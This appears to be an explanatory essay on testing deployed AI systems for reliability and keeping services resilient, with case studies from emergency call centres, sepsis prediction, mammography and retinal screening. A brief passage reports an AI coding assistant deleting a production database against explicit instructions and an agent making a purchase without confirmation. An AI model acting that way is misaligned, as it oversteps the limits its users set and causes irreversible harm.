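# Resilience and redundancy in AI safety: testing AI for its intended function and keeping services running when it fails

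## What it means for an AI system to be reliable and a service to be resilient

An organisation that relies on an AI system needs evidence that the system does its job and a way to carry on when it doesn't. Engineers treat the first as a matter of reliability and the second as a matter of resilience. They had worked on both for decades, in missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants, before organisations began using AI systems to answer telephones.

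The emergency call centre in New Orleans is a small example. Its staff handle over a thousand emergency calls a day, according to *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), and since April 2026 an AI system has answered the city's 311 non-emergency line. In July the centre was testing another tool for the burst of 911 calls that follows a car crash. Tyler (2026) reports in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* that the tool answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It is meant to separate urgent calls about that crash from unimportant ones.

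The tool's reliability is how often it sorts those calls correctly. What happens to callers when it stops or sorts wrongly depends on how many operators the call centre has on shift and whether anyone checks the calls that the tool set aside. If the tool stopped, callers would presumably wait in the queue as they did before, but a wrongly sorted call could be much worse.

### Reliability, resilience and redundancy

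Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. If T is the time until the first failure, then reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t). To use the formula, someone must first define what counts as a failure and specify the conditions of use, meaning the users, inputs, equipment, workload and surroundings in which the system operates. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also require documented evidence, which they point out goes out of date. A change of prompt, model, software tool or policy creates a different system, so the operator has to retest whatever the change affects.

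Reliability can depend heavily on the stated period. Suppose a tool sorts each call with 99 percent accuracy, and its errors are independent. Its reliability over 100 calls, meaning the chance that it sorts all of them correctly, is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

Average accuracy also does not show whether an AI system fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps) several times on each task, recording its success rate p on that task, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed half the time. Agent A always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so p is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency score is 1. Agent B succeeds half the time on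 every task, so p is always 0.5 and its score is 0. An organisation can give people the tasks that Agent A fails, but it cannot do this with Agent B, which may fail on any task. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Its data stop in early 2026 or before, so they do not show how the much stronger models released since then behave, but capability and reliability remain distinct quantities whatever the newer models score.

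Resilience is the ability of a service to keep its essential functions going through a failure and to recover afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts resilience measures into four groups: those that resist a shock, absorb it, help recovery, and adapt the system so that the next shock does less damage. Its example of absorbing a shock is keeping people able to maintain critical functions when AI fails. It also notes that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work for AI.

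A service includes its staff, who have to be able to get to work. According to the same report, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. But flight delays continued because road and rail delays kept airline employees at home, a weakness that testing the runways would not have revealed.

In AI policy, "resilience" can also describe a whole society. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda drawn up with scientists from 13 countries, has a section on "societal resilience". The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses "AI resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt as powerful AI spreads. Its examples include better spam filters and insurance for fraud victims. A hospital or benefits office has the narrower problem of keeping one service running when one of its own tools fails. The research institute RAND argues that a durable strategy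 depends less on how developers build models than on how organisations deploy them and on the setting around them. This applies to both a whole society and a single service.

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function continues if one of them fails. If an AI system and its backup each fail on one call in 100, both fail on one call in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. Often they are not. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied.

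Redundancy is one way to make a service resilient, but it doesn't guarantee resilience. A backup doesn't help during a night-time failure if nobody on the night shift can start it. Some work needs no backup because it can wait. Questions to a city information line, for example, can usually be answered the next morning.

### Reliable tools in fragile services, and the reverse

On 3 September 2026, Claude was down for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, according to Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). Backspace sells telephone and internet connections, so it has an interest in the subject, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on its views. A system whose only outage in a year lasted three hours would be available a respectable 99.97 percent of the time. But a company that relied on that system for all its customer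 calls, with no staff to take over, would have no customer service for those three hours.

When an AI system that answers calls fails, people have to take the calls it was handling. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that the San Diego County sheriff's office uses AI to answer and sort calls to its non-emergency line before passing them on. The supplier, Motorola Solutions, puts the volume at 250,000 calls a year and the "deflection rate" at 71 percent. If that rate is the share of calls that never reach a dispatcher, people handle about 200 of roughly 685 calls a day. Without the AI system they would face all 685, more than three times their normal load. The deflection rate doesn't show whether the office has kept enough dispatchers to cope.

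A service may have enough staff present, but they may lack the authority to act. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real ones, who spends a week looking for someone at the hospital who can override the AI scheduling system and finds no one. Such a scheduler could fill every shift correctly, and the ward would still be fragile because nobody could correct the system when it went wrong.

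A clinic can be resilient even if its AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the clinical notes, is unreliable. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with usual note-taking in outpatient clinics. Both reduced some measures of burnout among doctors, but both produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Judged on their notes alone, such scribes are unreliable, but the doctor was in the room, can correct the draft, and can write the note unaided if the software stops. This protection depends on the doctor reading the draft closely. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that the mistakes are hard to detect, so a hurried clinic may be less protected than its staff think.

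### Four ways AI can fail a service

A scribe's unnoticed error is a silent failure, in which the system keeps running but gives wrong or missing output without any warning. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. They also sketch a case where blame is hard to assign, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. Ordinary continuity plans do little about silent failures because they start only when somebody reports that a system is down.

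Continuity plans cover outages, in which a system stops responding or nobody can reach it. The remedy for AI is the same as for any other software, which is to switch to a fallback: simpler software, another AI system or people. In a recent UK case involving ordinary software, a cyber-attack that the prime minister described as AI-enabled took the online platform for universal credit, a benefit that millions receive, out of service for six days. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) quotes the government department as saying that regular payments continued and that Jobcentres and telephone lines stayed open. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) adds that 600 civil servants moved to the telephone lines, and that some claimants still reported missed or late payments. The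 department had payment arrangements that worked without the website, and staff it could reassign. An organisation that adopted AI to employ fewer people may have a continuity plan but too few staff to carry it out, or its staff may have lost the necessary skills through disuse.

An AI agent can also do damage by acting. Rabanser and colleagues list a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Continuity plans cover part of this, because organisations already keep copies of their data against ransomware and hardware faults. Those copies help only if the agent had no access to them. The plans are less likely to name who revokes the agent's permissions, or to explain how staff will find everything the agent changed before anyone noticed. Pan and colleagues recommend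 specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were "an untrusted service account".

Finally, a system may be withdrawn even while it is working perfectly. A supplier can retire a model or end a contract, a court can order a halt, or a government can ban a product. Plans for the loss of a supplier cover some of this, but plans for outages assume that the system will come back, and borrowed staff who can answer the telephones for six days can't do so for a year. Buying a replacement model doesn't immediately restore the old position either, because the replacement is a new system and the old one's test results don't transfer to it.

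### Why a reliable system can still be unsafe

In all four cases, the organisation would recognise the failure if it saw it. But harm can also come from a system that does exactly what its designers specified. This is the central argument of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a leading figure in system safety. Aerospace engineers created that discipline in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, as she explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*.

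Leveson (2019) discusses the Boeing 787 airliner. Models had predicted that its lithium batteries would have thermal problems once in 10 million flight hours, but two of them overheated within two weeks in 2013. One module monitored the battery bay for smoke and controlled the fans and ducts that would carry smoke overboard. A power unit monitored battery voltage and, when the voltage fell, shut down various electronics, including the ventilation. A failing battery could produce smoke and low voltage together, in which case the power unit shut off the ventilation and the smoke could not leave the aircraft. All the software had met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

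A second copy of the same software would not have helped, because it would also have shut off the ventilation. This is one reason *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on the website of Leveson's research group, recommends other measures over redundancy: removing the hazard, cutting needless complexity, or loosening the links between components so that a problem in one does not spread.

The *Singapore Consensus* has two terms for this distinction. Verification is the question "did I build the system right?" and validation is the question "did I build the right system?" The 787's software passed verification. An imaginary version of the New Orleans tool could also pass if its specification treated every call from within 200 metres of a crash as a repeat report. It could follow that rule without error for years and still set aside the call from a man having a stroke in a flat across the road.

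A system can also be safe without being reliable. A call-sorting tool that failed to sort half its calls but passed them straight to an operator would do a poor job of saving labour, but it would be quite safe.

Some reliability engineers think Leveson's conclusion, that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", can mislead. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, written by someone with more than thirty years in the field, accepts that either property can occur without the other but maintains that they are correlated. Both claims can be true. Across many plants, those that break down less may well hurt fewer people. Leveson's argument requires only that the operator of one particular system can't offer a reliability figure as proof that it is safe.

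### How the ideas entered AI principles

The first intergovernmental standard on AI, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), addresses these ideas in Principle 1.4. Under this principle, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", so that they "function appropriately" in conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The principle extends the engineers' requirement of stated conditions to include those the designer would rather avoid. A 2024 revision added that people must be able to step in when a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. According to the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, such systems should be capable of being "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". A hospital or call centre can decommission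 a system safely only if it has another way of doing the system's work, which the principle leaves to the operator.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more detailed definitions in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. A system is valid when objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". It is reliable when it can "perform as required, without failure", for a given time under given conditions. "Safe" is a separate characteristic, which is consistent with Leveson's argument.

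NIST applies "secure and resilient" to both AI systems and "the ecosystems in which they are deployed". They are resilient if they can "withstand unexpected adverse events", or keep their functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The ecosystem includes the staff and the fallback, which the OECD's wording leaves out. Neither text is binding; enforceable duties come from laws and sector rules.

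NIST also asks people who report a system's accuracy to use "clearly defined and realistic test sets" that represent the conditions of expected use. In New Orleans, those conditions would be a recent crash, with every operator busy and frightened people calling from the roadside.

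## Testing an AI system in the conditions where it will be used

Suppose the New Orleans tool correctly sorted 97 percent of a thousand recordings of such calls. That figure would mean little to a city official who didn't also know what counted as a wrong decision, what kinds of calls the testers chose, and whether the supplier had changed the tool since the test. Pan and colleagues draw the three requirements (a definition of failure, the conditions of use and documented evidence) as a triangle, because a claim about reliability doesn't hold if any of them is missing.

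### What a reliability claim contains

For a tool that sorts emergency calls, the worst mistake is to set aside an urgent call. Sending an operator a repeat report of a crash is also a mistake, but it wastes only a minute or so. Testers should count the two separately, because repeat reports probably far outnumber urgent calls and an average would mostly reflect the decisions that matter least. Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results. Under that definition, a tool would fail if it sorted a call correctly but told the caller that an ambulance was coming when nobody had sent one.

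They count it as a success when a system hands a case to a person because it lacks the information to decide. That makes sense for a single case, but the definition also needs a limit on how often a system may do this. Otherwise, a system that handed over every case would have a perfect record and be useless.

The conditions of use need just as much detail. Some callers are hurt, some speak little English, and a few are hoaxers. The tool also depends on the position the phone reports, and an error could put a caller on the wrong side of the 200-metre line. Pan and colleagues would add the changes the operator can expect, such as Mardi Gras in New Orleans. With the streets full, many more people with unrelated emergencies would be within 200 metres of any crash.

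The evidence is a record of what the testers did: which version they tested, when, on which calls, and who decided the right answers. It must also state how much use the failures occurred in. Pan and colleagues show why with reports from companies that tested self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements, or exits from self-driving mode, which was the most of the four companies they compared. Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further. Per thousand miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many. For the call tool, the equivalent of miles is the number of calls it handled. (How many calls a test needs is a statistical question, which the next section takes up.)

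### From laboratory data to the site's own records

Developers usually gather evidence about a system in stages, starting with laboratory data and then using records from the actual site. Next they can run the system in parallel, so that it processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. Limited live use follows, and then full use. Each stage tends to cost more than the one before, and from limited live use onwards the system's mistakes can hurt people.

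The AI dispatcher in *DispatchMAS* (2025) is at the laboratory stage. Its developers had another AI agent play the callers in 100 simulated emergencies, and asked four doctors with emergency training to judge the dispatcher's questions and advice. A test like this endangers nobody and can include emergencies that a real call centre sees once in ten years. Pan and colleagues recommend testing ordinary conditions first and then concentrating on edge cases, because a random selection may include few dangerous ones. Testers of a call tool could add sirens to the recordings, cut off the location data halfway through a call, or send in ten times the usual number of calls. But they can't learn from simulated callers how real people behave on a call, where they may shout, hang up, or hand the phone to a child.

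Testing an AI system on recordings from the place where it will be used reproduces some of the conditions it will face. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes software that listens to calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical centre and predicts whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. Its developers trained and tested it on unedited recordings of real calls. In Norway, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, similarly used past calls to explore whether AI could help to spot strokes. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in their review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, recommend testing such systems on live calls before they enter routine use.

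Site records can also expose a disagreement about the right answer, as they did with a tool for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, had sold hundreds of hospitals a model that gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study in which Karandeep Singh and colleagues there tested the model on about 38,000 past admissions to their own hospital.

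The Michigan team measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18 percent of patients, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

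Most of the gap came from the definition. Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score and, with the same order, set the onset time the model was meant to predict. The Michigan team excluded scores from after the clinician had acted, because a warning doesn't help someone who is already treating the patient. Singh said that Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital, but not that its calculations were wrong. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, later tested the same version in two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7 percent of cases, and the median warning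 time was zero minutes.

Epic has since replaced that model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that version 2, released in November 2022, learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Epic's internal tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results in use were close to or better than the supplier's figures.

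The results still varied widely between sites. To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Between 13 and 26 percent of alerts were correct, depending on the site. The study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a standard blood count came back, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60 percent of the rest means catching about 42 percent of the total. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

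### Running in parallel

Records show how a system would have done in the past, with the images or calls that somebody chose to keep. Google's breast-screening software shows what live data can add. In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram, and a panel settles the difficult cases. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, describe how Google and its NHS partners tested the software in steps. (Both authors work for Google.)

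The researchers began with old mammograms from about 116,000 women at five screening services. With 39 months of follow-up, they could check whether the software spotted cancers that doctors found only later, which isn't possible in a parallel run of a few weeks. The software detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the original first reader. It also picked up a quarter of the cancers that both readers had missed and that emerged between screenings.

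The researchers then fed the software live mammograms from 12 London sites, 9,266 cases in total, without letting the results affect anyone's care. The new images differed from the historical ones, and the researchers had to adjust the threshold during the run. If the software had already been making decisions, women might have received wrong results before the adjustment. During the live run, the software's reading was typically ready 17.7 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading took more than two days.

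Parallel running is also a good way to compare two versions. At the four health systems in the sepsis study, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 kept scoring silently, so Wong and colleagues could compare them on the same patients.

Parallel testing works less well for a system that talks. A mammogram is the same whoever reads it, but a caller answers the questions that the operator asks, and the AI might have asked different ones. The New Orleans tool is also hard to test this way because it takes calls only when every operator is busy, so nobody is free to handle those calls while the AI is tested alongside.

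### Testing people and the AI together

A person usually has to describe the situation to the AI system or decide what to do with its answer, and good results can be lost at either point. The clearest evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised study from Oxford.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

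The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the full scenario directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the correct next step 56.3 percent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, no better than the control group.

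In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only partial information. Even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, many people didn't include it in their final answer. This is partly understandable, because only about a third of the conditions that the models suggested were correct. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

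Bean and colleagues tried two common, cheaper substitutes for testing with real people. They gave the models exam questions on the same medical topics, and the scores barely correlated with how well people did with those models. They also replaced the human participants with simulated ones, played by a language model. The simulated participants got better results than the real people and varied less, and their results predicted the human ones only weakly. This is a reason for caution about the 100 simulated calls in *DispatchMAS*.

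The participants were acting out an illness, and people with real symptoms may describe them better or worse. All three models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. A newer model may well ask about a symptom the patient forgot to mention, but neither this study nor a higher exam score can show whether it does.

Professionals can also overrule an AI system when it is right. After the parallel run, Google's researchers ran an experiment in which 22 qualified mammogram readers, working in panels of two, settled 8,732 cases. In one arm they saw the opinions of two human readers, and in the other they saw one human opinion and the AI's. The arrangement with AI was about as accurate as the usual one and needed an estimated 46 percent fewer human readings. But the panels overruled the software in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling a woman who had cancer, and a test of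 the software alone would have counted those cases as successes.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of the software that listens for cardiac arrest. The trial measured what matters to the patient, whether dispatchers recognised more cardiac arrests when they received the software's alerts. The alerts made no significant difference.

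### Limited live use and full use

Experiments with volunteers don't reproduce the building, queues and internet connection that a system will have to work with. Google discovered how much these matter when it took another of its systems to Thailand. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it was more than 90 percent accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Thai patients had been waiting up to ten weeks because the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients.

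Over eight months, Google researchers visited 11 clinics that were using a deep learning system to screen patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the software required. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics then told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Images also had to travel over slow connections to Google's servers. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

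None of these problems was a wrong diagnosis. The rejected photographs were successes under the rule that handing a case to a person counts as a success, but some patients lost a day's work because of them. Testing on old photographs from the same clinics might have revealed the problem with the light, but not the problems with the internet or the journey to the specialist. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes the remedy. Without any change to the software, eye specialists would review the unreadable images together with the patient's records and refer only those who needed it.

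The software nevertheless remained accurate in clinical use. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its recommendation immediately, and a retina specialist checked every image afterwards as a precaution. The software found 91.4 percent of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, against 84.8 percent for the specialists, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Understanding how the system performed in practice requires both this accuracy study and the interviews with nurses.

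An emergency call centre could use the same safeguard. It might let the tool answer calls on one shift and have a person listen, within a few minutes, to every call the tool set aside. This wouldn't prevent every harm, since a few minutes can be too long in a cardiac arrest, but it would limit how long a mistake went unnoticed.

Full use exposes a system to more patients and more varied conditions, including unusual patients, badly maintained cameras, and staff who joined after the training course. By 2025 the eye software had screened 600,000 people in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's results for a random sample of about 1 percent, from 45 sites, with the judgement of American eye doctors. The software caught 97.0 percent of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4 percent of the other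 patients. These figures cover only the 3,941 patients with readable photographs. Another 596, or 13 percent of the sample, had photographs that nobody could grade.

The Indian data also show why a laboratory test can mislead even when its accuracy figures are right. Only 3.7 percent of the patients had severe disease, so just 50.7 percent of the software's positive results were correct. In a laboratory set with equal numbers of healthy and severely diseased eyes, about 96 percent would have been correct. A clinic that used the laboratory figure to plan specialist appointments would book far too few.

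The system has also done well in Western Australia. ReachMD's *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (2025) reports that it found every case needing referral in a mobile service for First Nations people in the Pilbara. Google now licenses the system to other companies, one of which plans to screen about a million people in Thailand over ten years, according to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025). Licensees may use different cameras and a different procedure for unreadable images, so the earlier Thai results give good reason to expect success but don't prove it.

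### When a change makes old evidence invalid

The same is true when an organisation changes a system it already uses. The supplier of a call-sorting tool might move to a newer model that is better on average but handles slurred speech differently. Someone might edit the prompt to shorten the tool's questions, and the tool might then stop asking whether anyone is trapped. The mapping software might start reporting a caller's position in another format, which would stop the 200-metre rule from working.

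A change in workflow is easier to overlook because the software stays the same. If the call centre tested the tool with a supervisor reviewing every call the tool set aside, and then moved the supervisor to other work, its test results would be for an arrangement it no longer used.

To retest only the parts a change affects, the operator has to know which they are. Engineers can often trace them in ordinary software, but this is harder with a language model, because a new sentence in the prompt can alter its answers to seemingly unrelated questions. A sensible minimum would be to replay a fixed set of recorded calls, including the worst the centre has had, after every change, however small. A new model should also have a parallel run, with the alert thresholds set again. Replaying recordings can't test a change in what the staff do, so such a change needs another period of limited live use.

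Some systems change without anyone editing them. An AI agent that stores notes from earlier jobs may handle a later job differently because of them, and a system that learns from its own experience can alter itself more deeply. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each lasting update of this second kind as a repair, with a version number, an independent test, and a comparison of failure rates before and after. They would also require a person to approve any update with serious consequences. An organisation that can't see when such updates happen doesn't know which version its test results apply to.

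## How much reliability a test can show

A test gives limited evidence of reliability, even when we know which version of the tool was tested. Suppose the New Orleans centre plays 300 recorded calls to its tool, and the tool sorts every one correctly. The tool may still fail later. The result only makes high failure rates implausible, and a short calculation shows which rates those are.

### What a test without failures shows

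If a tool fails on each call with probability p, independently of the other calls, the chance of n calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool with a 2 percent failure rate would complete 300 calls without a failure only about 0.2 percent of the time. A tool with a 0.1 percent failure rate would do so about 74 percent of the time, so the test is of little use for distinguishing it from a tool that never fails.

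Statisticians usually look for the failure rate p at which n trials would produce no failures only 5 percent of the time, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A run of 300 calls without a failure supports a claim that the tool fails on no more than about 1 percent of calls. A claim of at most one failure in a thousand needs about 3,000 such calls, and one in a million needs about three million. Even if the tool handled all of New Orleans's thousand or so emergency calls a day, reaching three million would take about eight years, and the supplier would surely have changed the model by then.

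A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the tool got one of the 300 calls wrong, the limit would be 1.6 percent, and the centre would need about 475 calls in total, with no further failure, to get back to 1 percent. After fixing the fault, the developers would need fresh recordings to restore the original claim, because they would have adjusted the tool to pass the same 300.

The limit also depends on which calls count toward n. If only 50 of the 300 recordings were urgent, only those 50 could show whether the tool sets aside urgent calls, and the limit on that mistake is about 6 percent. The calls may also not be independent. Suppose the recordings came from 30 crashes with ten callers each, and the tool tended to sort all the calls about a crash correctly or all of them wrongly. The centre would then have closer to 30 trials than 300, and a limit near 10 percent.

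### Counting failures in real use

Records from real use can cover far more activity than a test, but they raise the same problem of independence. Pan and colleagues show how much independence matters using Californian reports on self-driving cars from Waymo, Zoox, Cruise and Pony AI, which list 479 disengagements in all. Cruise had 154 disengagements, or 0.120 per thousand miles, while Pony AI had 43 but a higher rate of 0.225 per thousand miles.

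The researchers then asked whether each company's cars were improving. Their model estimates each month's disengagements by multiplying the miles driven by a disengagement rate that rises or falls by a constant percentage each month. The simplest version assumes that disengagements follow a Poisson distribution, as they would if each happened independently. The variance of the monthly counts would then equal the expected number. Cruise's and Zoox's counts came close to this, but Waymo's varied about twice as much and Pony AI's about three times as much. Their disengagements bunched in some months, perhaps because the companies changed their routes or fleets.

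Bunched failures provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the margin of error must grow by the square root of the extra variance. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 2.1 percent a month. Under the simple model the standard error was 1.1 percentage points, which looked like weak evidence of progress. After the correction it was 1.6 points, and the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percent a month to a rise of about 1 percent. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course in Waymo's position would have been to keep monitoring rather than report an improvement. The evidence of improvement at Cruise (7 percent a month) and Pony AI (14 percent) held up after the correction. Zoox's rate was flat, but its cars had driven too little to show much either way.

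The same reasoning applies to tests without a failure. If failures tend to cluster enough to double the variance, 300 calls without a failure provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to 2 percent.

These figures describe cars from 2019 and earlier. They count disengagements rather than crashes, and a disengagement usually depends on a human driver deciding to take over, so the records miss dangerous moments when nobody did. But they do include the miles driven, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. For AI agents, the equivalent of miles would be hours of work or the number of times an agent used a tool, and Pan and colleagues point out that no public repository yet pairs agents' failures with such figures. We know that a Replit assistant deleted a database, but not how often this happens, because nobody has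 published how many tasks such assistants completed without deleting anything.

### Where testing runs out

Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a target that Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model of how other industries treat rare disasters. By the calculation above, supporting a claim that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

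Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also showed that, at such low failure rates, two apparent shortcuts still take an impractical amount of testing. The first is to extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs. The second is to run several independently written programs and multiply their failure rates, which requires showing that the programs fail independently.

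Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered what someone with no other evidence about a system should believe after watching it work without a failure. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, then after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n also have none is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about a half. A tool that has sorted 300 calls without a mistake therefore has roughly an even chance of sorting the next 300 without one. Being confident about the next million calls requires either many millions of past calls without a mistake or strong evidence of some other kind.

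Most services don't need a target as strict as aviation's. A tool that mishandled one urgent call in a thousand might compare well with tired operators at the end of a night shift. But even a tiny failure rate can matter when a service has a very large number of users. If a chatbot answered 100 million medical questions a year and gave a dangerous answer to one in a million, it would give 100 dangerous answers annually.

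Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can cheaply run millions of simulated conversations, which solves the problem of sample size. But simulated users were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford study of medical chatbots, so three million simulated calls without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in a million only for simulated callers.

### Getting further with fewer trials

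The stress tests of edge cases that Pan and colleagues recommend can make each trial more informative. Suppose that the call tool fails only when a siren drowns out the caller and the location data drops out, and that these conditions occur together in one call in a thousand. Then 3,000 clean trials under those conditions support an upper limit of one in a thousand on the failure rate there, and one in a million overall. Testing on ordinary calls would take far more trials to support the same overall limit. However, the overall limit holds only if the tool doesn't fail under other conditions. If it also sometimes fails on quiet calls with good location data, the stress test will miss those failures.

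Converting the results of a stress test into a failure rate is also harder for AI than for hardware. Engineers who bake an electronic component in an oven can use known relations between temperature and ageing to estimate how long it would last at room temperature. Nobody has a similar relation for estimating how often a language model will fail in ordinary use from how often it fails on garbled prompts. Pan and colleagues accept that most recent tests of agents, which use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers invented, show how failures happen but can't show how often they happen without field data.

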